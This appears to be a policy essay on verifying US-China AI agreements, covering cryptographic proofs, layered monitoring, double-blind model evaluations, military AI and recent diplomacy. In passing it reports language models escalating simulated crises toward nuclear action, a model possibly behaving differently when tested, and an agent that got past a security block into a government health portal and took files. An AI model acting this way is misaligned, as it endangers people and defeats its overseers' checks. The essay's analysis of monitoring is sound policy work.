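A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend. The friend hides the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Someone who can see the colours always knows whether the friend swapped them, while someone who was bluffing would be right half the time. The chance of bluffing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers convince the friend that the balls differ without revealing which is red.

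Computers can do something similar with mathematical statements about secret data. In principle, this would be better than any sealed facility, because neither side would have to trust the other's hardware or send its records anywhere. In 2025, Harack and colleagues considered the method impractical at scale because it required an enormous amount of computation. They were also unsure whether most questions about AI compliance could be put in the necessary mathematical form.

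Related methods have become faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a way to check, in milliseconds instead of minutes, that an answer came from the model that supposedly produced it. The method relies on the observation that two models with sufficiently different outputs must also differ in their internal calculations, so a suitable test of those calculations can expose a substitute. It assumes that the model was trained correctly, so it does not help to check a training run.

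There may also be theoretical limits. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers computations that consult an outside source of answers, and cites an earlier proof that quick checking of such computations has limits even when nothing needs to stay secret. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second choice, to adopt if they mature.

As Harack and colleagues point out, even a perfect proof that a computation took place would not prove that no other computation did.

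### Six layers of verification

Each of these methods has a weakness that a determined state might exploit, which is the main reason for using several. Baker and colleagues set out six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself if states fully developed it:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
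| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar sensors estimate total computing, while secure computers repeat samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
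| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people can lie |
| Intelligence | Agencies gather evidence from informants, hacking and intercepted signals | More hostile, and hard for third countries to check |

Suppose each layer had a 50 per cent chance of catching a given violation. If the six layers were fully independent, the chance that at least one caught it would be about 98 per cent. If a single flaw disabled all three hardware layers, the remaining three would have an 87.5 per cent chance of catching it. If all six always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 50 per cent, the same as with one layer.

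Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but some share a weakness. Network taps and analogue sensors both need trusted computers to analyse the data they collect, so a hidden fault in those computers could defeat both. A state can also practise in secret on a copy of the equipment, and would cheat only once it expected to get past every layer. The human layers are valuable partly because they fail for different reasons. For example, a flaw in a chip would not make an engineer less willing to report a violation.

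Extra layers also produce extra false alarms. If each of six independent layers flagged an innocent site 1 per cent of the time, about 6 per cent of innocent sites would set off at least one alarm. The layers also do not protect secrets equally well. Commitments reveal almost nothing, while an interviewer may hear about unrelated projects, and an intelligence agency looks for secrets. If the hardware layers became reliable, a state might feel safe offering fewer interviews, but its rival would probably keep spying.

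### Trials so far

The first practical trial used harmless substitutes for real secrets. In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with staff from Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). They used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's confidential models, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of the institute's test questions.

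Each side first provided a fake version of its material so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real thing. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code, which ran in an enclave on a Microsoft cloud computer. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. Rival governments would take far longer, though they could reuse a test once they had approved it.

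OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial did not protect any real secrets. On 27 August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a 2026 trial that did, in which outside testers examined one of Google's Gemini Flash Lite models with confidential questions. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions.

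Two groups took part. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, used unpublished questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The trial also dealt with a problem the 2024 version had left open, that the code itself may be secret. Either side could black out parts of its code, and the system then restricted those parts to approved basic operations, none of which could send data out of the enclave.

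The trial shows that two organisations can test a real commercial secret with another real secret. It is weaker evidence that rival states could do the same, because Google supplied both the model and the cloud computers, and the testers had to assume that Google and the chip manufacturers would not work together against them. The test ran on a single H100, while the largest sites have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands. The testers also examined only how a finished model answers questions, whereas the reference agreement is about how models are trained. More trials are likely, since NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations. NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

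Researchers measured leakage in the six limited tasks that Daley cites, but none of these trials measured how much a hostile tester could learn.

Such measurements matter because even a yes-or-no verdict reveals some information. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to place a number in one of 1,024 ranges. A monitoring state that could choose its questions freely could therefore work out the size of a secret dataset quite precisely, even if each answer looked harmless. The monitored state would want to approve the questions in advance and limit their number. Cankaya notes that deliberate faults can also leak information one bit at a time, and proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum fault rate and investigate if it is exceeded.

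### Tests that miss the point

Even a perfectly secure verification system can check compliance with an ineffective rule. Baker and colleagues point out that monitors could prove that a training run used fewer than a set number of operations, or that a model scored below a set level on a test of dangerous abilities, without showing that the rule reduced the danger. A limit on operations, for example, can become too loose as algorithms improve.

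Rules about what AI models can do are closer to what governments care about, but they depend on tests that don't yet work well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the science of evaluating models as in its early stages, so many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve every security problem.

Keeping the tests secret also means that the monitored state has to let software it cannot fully read examine its most valuable data, and that software might be searching for something other than violations. Harack and colleagues suggest that the monitored state run its own tests on the hidden parts, and that researchers develop public methods for showing that a secret test does what its owner claims. They don't expect such methods to be perfect.

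### Human or automated assessors?

Automated tests can check only what somebody thought to program. A human assessor could notice something odd, ask for more records and judge whether an unusual result has an innocent explanation. But the assessor might remember secrets they saw, whereas engineers can wipe a computer's memory after a test.

Harack and colleagues describe a compromise in which human assessors would step in only when the automated tests gave an unclear result. The assessors would work inside the neutral data centre, see only the records that the monitored state agreed to show them, and send out only a yes or no for each judgement. Afterwards they might have to agree not to work for any government or major AI company for several years. In extreme cases they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

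Human assessors would also be of limited help with the largest records. Nobody can read a training dataset of many terabytes, so they would mostly see summaries produced by the same software whose findings were in doubt. They would be more useful for short documents, such as an operator's plan for using a model.

An AI assessor could read much more than a person, and engineers could delete it afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an AI system trusted by both sides could check complex properties while keeping the details private, and Cankaya's design allows for AI agents that screen the records. It would be difficult to find a model that both governments trust. An American model might overlook American violations, and the Chinese government could not rule this out by examining the weights. Each side could use its own model, with a verdict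 released only when the two models agreed, but either side could then block an unfavourable verdict by making its model disagree.

### How much difference would this make?

Imperfect technology can still make an agreement possible. In the worked example of Coe and Vaynman's model, the most revealing monitoring ruled out any deal, but a method that did a little over a third less damage would have made one possible. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why partly reducing leakage can matter a great deal when a negotiation is close to succeeding.

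Commitments probably offer the largest improvement for the effort they require, because they preserve evidence while revealing almost nothing. Confidential computing could already protect commercial secrets between companies or friendly governments. Between the United States and China, it would need physical guards and a second, independent check. Network devices suit rivals better, but nobody has demonstrated one in hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs would help most, but they are the furthest from being usable for large training runs.

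These tools all protect the information inside the computers. They do little to hide where a data centre is, how many chips it has or how its cables run, because inspectors have to examine the building before they can trust the equipment. Governments that worry mainly about theft of their models would therefore gain more from these tools than armies that worry about their data centres being found.

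Governments would also have to decide how much evidence to preserve. Cankaya doubts that totals, such as the number of operations in a run, are enough to expose covert development. He wants commitments that can identify every piece of AI work, so that monitors can check for almost any violation. The system would then be useful for future agreements, but it could also be used to check for things nobody had agreed to restrict. The reference agreement needs much less evidence. A government worried about these extra checks could insist on equipment that supports only the agreed tests, and accept that a new rule might require new equipment.

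Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may block verification before its technical limits do. One such problem is deciding what to do when the codes don't match. A mismatch could come from cheating, faulty software or a broken chip. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. The two governments would need to agree in advance how many mismatches to tolerate, and how much more the monitored state must reveal when there are too many.

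## Why are some uses of AI harder to verify than others?

The reference agreement depends on monitors being able to count the operations in a training run. Many other uses of AI, including the military uses that worry governments most, have no comparable quantity to count.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that whether states manage to control a technology by treaty depends on how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Dual use alone cannot explain why states control some technologies and not others, because nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses.

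### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe call the ease of telling military from civilian uses "distinguishability". It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military and civilian versions come from different production lines, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. The harder it is to tell military from civilian uses, the more the monitoring state needs spies or inspectors.

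"Integration" is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated. Inspecting a highly integrated technology reveals more information unrelated to the agreement. For example, an inspector checking a civilian drone factory for hidden armed drones would also learn how many military drones the country could build in wartime.

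The two properties give four combinations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles from 1970, early satellites) | Inspections expose too much, but spies or limited inspections may be enough (warships, aircraft, artillery) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need close inspections but can tolerate them (nuclear material, chemical weapons) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements (cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites) |

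Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapon technologies. They split some of these into periods because the technology changed, which gave them 29 cases.

Long-range missiles became easier to control. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space rockets, so American analysts struggled to tell the two apart. By 1971 the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites, while the missiles had moved into hardened silos. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT I, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise. Both changes happened in the same years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the agreement.

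Arms control in space became harder over time. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit but had no provisions for verifying the ban, because American officials thought their own intelligence could spot a violation. During the 1970s, spacecraft became able to dock with satellites, and a craft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list. The Americans refused, but had trouble finding a way to prove it was harmless. Three rounds of talks failed, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information.

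The same nuclear plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no security concern beyond the nuclear programme.

Tanks and combat aircraft are easy to recognise, but inspectors who visit military bases to count them can learn a great deal about an army. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe therefore restricted when and where inspectors could go. Under the Korean armistice, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

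### How far to trust the theory

The theory fits these cases well, partly because few outcomes would contradict it. Biotechnology is in the dead zone and has a treaty, but Vaynman and Volpe count it as support because the Biological Weapons Convention had serious verification problems. For technologies that are hard to distinguish but have few uses, they say their prediction fits both the successful nuclear negotiations and the failed missile talks of 1964. Anyone who rates a technology's distinguishability also knows how the talks about it ended.

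The cases also leave out technologies that are neither weapons nor weapon platforms, such as microprocessors and manufacturing methods. Vaynman and Volpe explain that states had little to gain from limiting these technologies, so the absence of treaties on them would prove nothing. AI chips and data centres would be excluded too, so the theory applies to them only by analogy.

### Five kinds of AI

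Vaynman and Volpe treat AI as one technology and place it in the dead zone. But a training cluster and an armed drone pose different problems, so it helps to rate them separately. The ratings below are rough judgements:

| | Can monitors tell what the agreement bans from what it allows? | What could inspections expose? | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training clusters | Yes, with records of chip use, if the rule concerns size | A lot if military work shares the site, otherwise much less | Nuclear plants |
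| Models in service | Rarely | Customers' data from across the economy | Modern satellites |
| Small, scattered clusters | Rarely, because they look like ordinary computing | Little at each site, but there are a great many sites | Biological laboratories |
| Military decision-support software | Hardly ever | How an army gathers intelligence and plans attacks | Cyber weapons |
| Autonomous weapons | They can see the vehicle but not the autonomy | Sensors, radio links and targeting methods | Drones |

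A large training cluster looks the same from the outside whether or not its work is military, so a ban on military training runs would be very hard to verify. The reference agreement avoids this problem by covering every run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. How hard it is to tell permitted uses from banned ones therefore depends on the rule as well as the technology. Governments can also limit what inspections expose by keeping classified work at other sites.

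Users can change what a deployed model does from one minute to the next, for example by having it summarise a sales report and then an intercepted message. Monitors could measure how much computing the model uses, but to find a forbidden use they would have to examine users' requests, and most users would be ordinary customers. The sealed tests described earlier might protect those customers' privacy, if negotiators could define the forbidden use precisely enough to test for it.

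Small clusters are a problem mainly because a state could combine them. At the chip speed used earlier, 5,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in 58 days. A state could split them among 50 containers of 100 chips each, although slow connections between the containers would lengthen the run. If monitors had a 2 per cent chance of finding each container during the run, they would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. But a company or university might own 100 chips, so finding one container would not reveal a violation.

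Decision-support software, which sorts intelligence, ranks targets and suggests plans, is hard to verify because its influence depends on whether officers question its advice or simply approve it. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, defence contractors have already built software that assigns tasks to drones automatically and proposes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. An American programme to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces also covers nuclear command and control. Inspectors who examined such a system would see much of what the army can see, but they still could not tell how much the software decides.

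### Why weapons are the hardest to verify

*Rolling text* (2025), from a UN group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS), provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Whether a drone fits this description can depend entirely on its software. A drone that waits for a person's approval and one that does not may have the same airframe, engine, camera and explosive.

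The INF Treaty's inspectors faced an easier version of this problem when they had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which used the same first stage. They could do this with neutron detectors because the SS-20's three warheads produced a different pattern of radiation from the SS-25's single warhead. This worked because the difference was physical and nobody could quickly turn an SS-25 into an SS-20.

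An army could change a drone's software overnight. Inspectors could take a cryptographic commitment to the approved version, but this would only prove what the drone was running when they looked. The drone would have to keep reporting to the other side to prove that nobody had changed its software since, and those reports could help an enemy find it during a war. Armies also have a legitimate reason to want drones that can act alone, since an enemy can jam the radio link to the operator. The forbidden autonomous mode might therefore be a standard backup setting.

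A weapon's behaviour also depends on its circumstances. A drone that attacks only with human approval in every test might attack without it if it loses its link to the operator. An operator who approves 100 targets in a minute has technically made every decision, but has spent an average of 0.6 seconds on each.

Rare failures are especially hard to find by testing. If a system made an unauthorised attack in one in 10,000 situations, inspectors would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, and the tests would have to resemble real combat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated the conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to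 current systems, but they show how a short test could miss the worst behaviour.

A model might also behave differently because it is being tested. Help Net Security compares this to malware that stays inactive until it reaches a real target. The system's records could show it following correct procedure throughout while its internal reasoning led towards an attack.

Finally, the platform itself is secret. To check how a drone chooses targets, inspectors would need to know what its sensors can detect and which objects it recognises. An enemy could use the same information to hide from the drone or deceive it. A sealed test could keep some of these details private, but the army being inspected would have to trust that its rival had not designed the test to find weaknesses.

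*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* concludes that arms control is unprepared for military AI and that AI researchers should lead on verification. It suggests that limits may be premature, and that governments could begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. It relies mainly on the example of nuclear weapons, because rival superpowers have the longest record of verifying limits on them. Vaynman and Volpe's theory suggests that this example is too encouraging, because military AI, unlike nuclear technology, is likely to spread through every part of an army.

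Help Net Security suggests starting with the computing power that each country devotes to military AI. This might work for large military models, but the software that guides a small drone may need very little computing power. Measuring computing power also would not show whether a person approves the drone's attacks.

### What states do instead

Governments sometimes make promises that they cannot verify. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement in two ways, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the broader version, people would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the narrower one, "no major military operation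 should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower version would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a person had ordered the operation.

China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention an agreement on military decisions. It reports that Xi called for more communication about AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The two governments do not appear to have published a joint text, which would leave each free to decide what it promised. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither has explained how the promise will work.

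The UN has made slower progress towards a written rule. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, and its 128 member states decide by consensus. In October 2026 a Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed that they negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons and finish a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

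On 21 November, the states told the expert group to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it would be legally binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

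Making the rules legally binding would not make them verifiable. The Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding but has no inspections. European and North American states agreed to inspect one another's forces under the Vienna Document, which is only a political commitment.

Another response is to limit something visible. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, because use is much easier to observe. Vaynman and Volpe recommend a similar approach to AI, with states agreeing on how to behave rather than on which systems they may own. But other states can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

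The behaviour also has to be observable. Nobody can tell from a bombed building whether a person approved the attack, so the Trump–Xi promise is hard to verify even afterwards. A ban on armed drones in a border zone or a cap on the number of large drones would be much easier to check. But these rules would also restrict drones that people control remotely, and armies that depend on those drones would probably object.

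Governments can also leave activities that are hard to verify out of an agreement. The UN experts' description covers systems that attack targets on their own, so it appears to exclude software that recommends a target to an officer. This exclusion makes the rules easier to agree on, but an army could comply by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends.

### Do unverified pledges change anything?

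A pledge can influence a government's own officials even if no foreigner checks it. If the government writes the pledge into its military doctrine, training and purchasing rules, a later leader who wanted to break it would have to change those rules or order many people to ignore them, and some might object or talk to the press. A vague pledge is less likely to have this effect. A June 2026 US directive on AI in national security keeps commanders accountable for how their forces use AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). But a commander can be accountable for an attack that nobody specifically approved.

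Critics can reply that a pledge restrains only honest governments. If a violation has a 5 per cent chance of becoming public, the threat of a penalty will deter it only if the penalty is at least 20 times as large as the gain from cheating. The strongest example is biological weapons. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969 and joined the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union also joined, then secretly built an enormous programme that Russia admitted to only in 1992. The Convention did not stop the programme, though the Soviet Union never gained an obvious military advantage from it.

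Italy had joined the Geneva Protocol but still used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. During the Second World War, the main European powers largely refrained from using gas against one another in battle. They could retaliate in kind, while Ethiopia could not, so fear of retaliation probably restrained them more than the Protocol did.

A pledge on military AI is therefore most likely to hold where a government would want to keep people in charge anyway. No leader has much to gain from letting software start a war, and in 2024 Xi and Joe Biden had already affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments would be much more tempted to cheat when defending against missiles or drone swarms, because waiting for a person's approval could mean losing the battle. They could also argue that such decisions are not "major" military operations.

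Even a weak pledge may help if each army is automating mainly because it expects the other to do so. But neither can see whether the other has stopped, and a government that slowed its weapons programme because of the pledge would bear most of the risk if its rival cheated.

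## Does verification create willingness to agree, or depend on it?

Governments can make promises to each other without being able to verify them, as Trump and Xi did on military AI. They can also develop better verification in the hope that stronger promises will follow. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what is preventing an agreement.

Supporters of the tools-first view argue that rivals will not seriously consider limits until they can verify compliance, so governments should develop the tools now. The newsletter amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that verification would let both countries slow AI development without naively trusting each other. Harack and colleagues write that investing in verification today can shape what is politically possible later. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* makes a similar case for security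 systems built into AI hardware.

On the interest-first view, verification tools cannot make two governments want restraint. A state that expects to win the race and keep its lead would lose by accepting a limit, even if it could perfectly verify the other side's compliance.

### What each view assumes

A simple calculation helps separate the two claims. Suppose a government assigns a value of 10 to an agreement that both countries keep, 0 to one that it keeps while its rival secretly cheats, and *r* to having no agreement. If it thinks the probability that its rival will cheat without being caught in time is *q*, it should sign when 10(1 − *q*) is greater than *r*.

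| What the government expects from a race | Value of the race (*r*) | Highest risk of undetected cheating it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| A costly draw | 6 | 40 per cent |
| A small advantage | 9 | 10 per cent |
| A lasting lead | 11 | None, so it refuses even perfect verification |

Better verification tools reduce *q*, the risk of cheating. They would change the decision of a government that expects a small advantage from the race and puts that risk at 30 per cent, but not that of a government that expects a lasting lead. A government that expects a costly draw might sign even with fairly crude tools. The two views therefore disagree more about what Washington and Beijing expect from the race than about verification.

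Those expectations can change. A government that came to fear losing control of its own AI would value racing less. The rival could also offer something in return for restraint, such as a limit set high enough to preserve the leader's advantage. If this offer raised the value of the agreement from 10 to 12, even the government expecting a lasting lead would accept a cheating risk of up to 8 per cent.

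*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. This is the tools-first premise, and it seems right for any limit that would put a country at a disadvantage if it kept the limit alone. But it does not follow that confidence would be enough to make restraint rational.

Timing is another argument for the tools-first view. Political interest can appear quickly, after an accident or a change of leader, and disappear just as quickly. Engineers need months to develop separate monitoring devices and years to add new functions to chips, so a government that waits for political interest before starting could finish too late.

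### Twenty years of preparing for a test ban

The best historical evidence on timing comes from the Group of Scientific Experts. After the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, diplomats in Geneva kept discussing a complete ban, and in 1976 they set up the group at Sweden's proposal. Seismologists from Western, Soviet and non-aligned countries worked out how to exchange and combine earthquake data. Their job was technical, and they did not have to agree on whether the resulting system would be good enough for a treaty.

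The group tested its ideas in three large trials. In 1984 the participants exchanged basic measurements, partly over the network that weather services use. In 1991 they exchanged much more of the raw recordings. In the third trial, which began in 1995, stations sent data to an experimental international centre near Washington. That trial became the starting point for the treaty's monitoring system.

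For most of this time the science had no visible effect on the politics. In 1982 the Reagan administration decided not to resume talks on a complete ban, although American seismologists stayed in the group. Formal negotiations began only in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and the United States and Russia had stopped testing, and diplomats finished the treaty in under three years.

This history suggests that existing verification tools shorten a negotiation once governments want one. Without the group, negotiators would have had to design a worldwide network from scratch, and the political opportunity might have passed. The United States continued the research while refusing to negotiate, so a government's support for verification research is weak evidence that it wants a treaty.

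The end of the talks also supports the interest-first view. India blocked the final text in Geneva in 1996, objecting that it did not commit the nuclear powers to give up their weapons. Better seismographs could not have met that objection, and the treaty's supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly instead. The United States and China signed the treaty but have not ratified it, and it is still not in force. Its monitoring network operates anyway and has been useful, detecting all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

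There is somewhat better evidence that technical work can change what a government will accept. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American scientists working with a private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Soviet officials had treated such access as spying for decades. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) credit the experiment with helping arms control agreements progress. In 1990 the two countries settled the verification rules for their older testing treaties.

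But the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, already wanted better relations by then. The experiments probably turned a general willingness to cooperate into terms both militaries could accept. It is hard to find a case in which a government that saw no benefit in restraint changed its mind because of a new instrument.

### Why good verification did not save New START

The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. Its verification had worked well for years. The two countries had carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged thousands of notifications about their missiles and bombers.

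Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, blaming American support for Ukraine. In terms of the calculation above, the war had changed what the agreement was worth to Russia. Neither side had found the instruments or procedures inadequate.

The war had also made monitoring riskier. Vladimir Putin complained that the United States wanted to inspect Russian bomber bases while helping Ukraine to attack them. An inspection that is tolerable in peacetime can therefore become dangerous a few years later. A verification system for AI would face this problem if the United States and China came close to war over Taiwan, and joint testing beforehand could not rule it out.

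In her work on agreements between enemies, Jane Vaynman emphasises domestic political change as a source of such openings, because it can leave a government unsure whether its rival still has the same intentions. An agreement with monitoring lets the government find out more without relying on the rival's goodwill. Gorbachev's rise fits this well. On this account, verification has the most influence on governments that are undecided about each other, and much less on those already sure the other is hostile.

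The United States and China have had no comparable change of leadership, but American policy has been volatile. Trump escalated a trade war with China in 2025 and was then remarkably warm to Xi in Washington in September 2026, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. Beijing has reason to wonder how long the warmth will last. It could therefore want an agreement soon, or be reluctant to admit monitors who might still be there when relations worsen.

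### What the United States and China have agreed so far

The United States and China began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes that round as a failure and notes that Foreign Ministry bureaucrats, rather than technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. China's state broadcaster reported in CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume government talks on AI.

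On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The American side proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

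Later that week, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two leaders agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet does not define an AI incident. The fact sheet calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it.

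The missing definition matters because the obvious cases differ. CCTV News reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data met a security block, found a way into a government health portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised publicly in late September. Such an incident might count because an AI system acted without permission, or might not count because it threatened neither China nor the United States.

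It is also unclear whether the channel has opened, and if so, when. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV in early October that he understood it was already operating. On 10 November, Bessent was still saying that a dialogue in Shenzhen would create it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue would also involve sharing testing methods.

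Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had taken steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne says the leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

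An incident channel needs very little verification, because each government decides what to report and neither has to open its data centres to inspectors. This made the channel easy to agree on, but it also means the channel gives little reassurance. If China reported nothing for a year, the United States could not tell whether there had been no incidents or China had not reported them.

Some Chinese commentary already points towards stronger obligations. *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), an article from the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), calls for the US and Chinese governments to settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what happens if they fail to. If they had a duty to report, each government would want to check whether the other had kept incidents quiet, and the best evidence would be in the records of companies and armies.

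### Do the two governments want restraint?

American officials say they want to reduce the risks of AI without giving up their lead. In May, Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead, and that its lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The first topic of discussion was keeping the most powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, which doesn't require either country to limit itself.

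Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, as supporting dialogue but warning that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". By that standard, a joint inspectorate with power over American data centres would probably be unacceptable, but a system that let each government check the other directly might be acceptable.

China's official media are more enthusiastic about cooperation in general. People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026) presents joint work on AI as a way to carry out what the two leaders agreed in May. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, a central figure in the unofficial talks between experts, told Yuyuan Tantian that the incident channel and measures against misuse were in China's interest. The article's main complaint is about who writes the rules. It argues that few other countries will accept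 AI standards if the United States sets them without Chinese participation.

The article also describes a disagreement about what the danger is. Americans in the talks asked whether people in China worried about AI escaping human control, while the Chinese participants were more concerned with specific harms from systems already in use. The vocabulary also causes trouble, because Chinese has one common word for both "safety" and "security". In the article, a Chinese negotiator says the September talks were so short that each side mostly set out its attitudes and concerns.

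The United States and China share some concerns about AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries in their original languages and finds overlapping concerns, including the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms. Reuters' *China, US share AI-control concerns but favour different safeguards* (2026) describes shared worries about losing control of AI. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CCTV that no country wants AI to take over, just as neither superpower wanted a nuclear war.

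Hinton's comparison is the best reason to think that *r*, the value of racing, could fall for both countries at once. If the danger comes from the technology itself, winning the race does not remove it. The Center for American Progress therefore argues that researchers need time to develop ways of controlling AI, and that the United States and China can create that time together. But two governments could both fear that AI might escape control and still not agree to slow down, because either might think its own laboratories would handle AI more carefully than its rival's.

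Each side also tends to see the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Bessent thinks Beijing is talking because the United States is ahead. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators think Washington called for talks because it fears China is gaining the advantage. If both governments believed they were winning, each would demand the better terms, and verification would not bring their demands closer together.

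### The American case against an agreement

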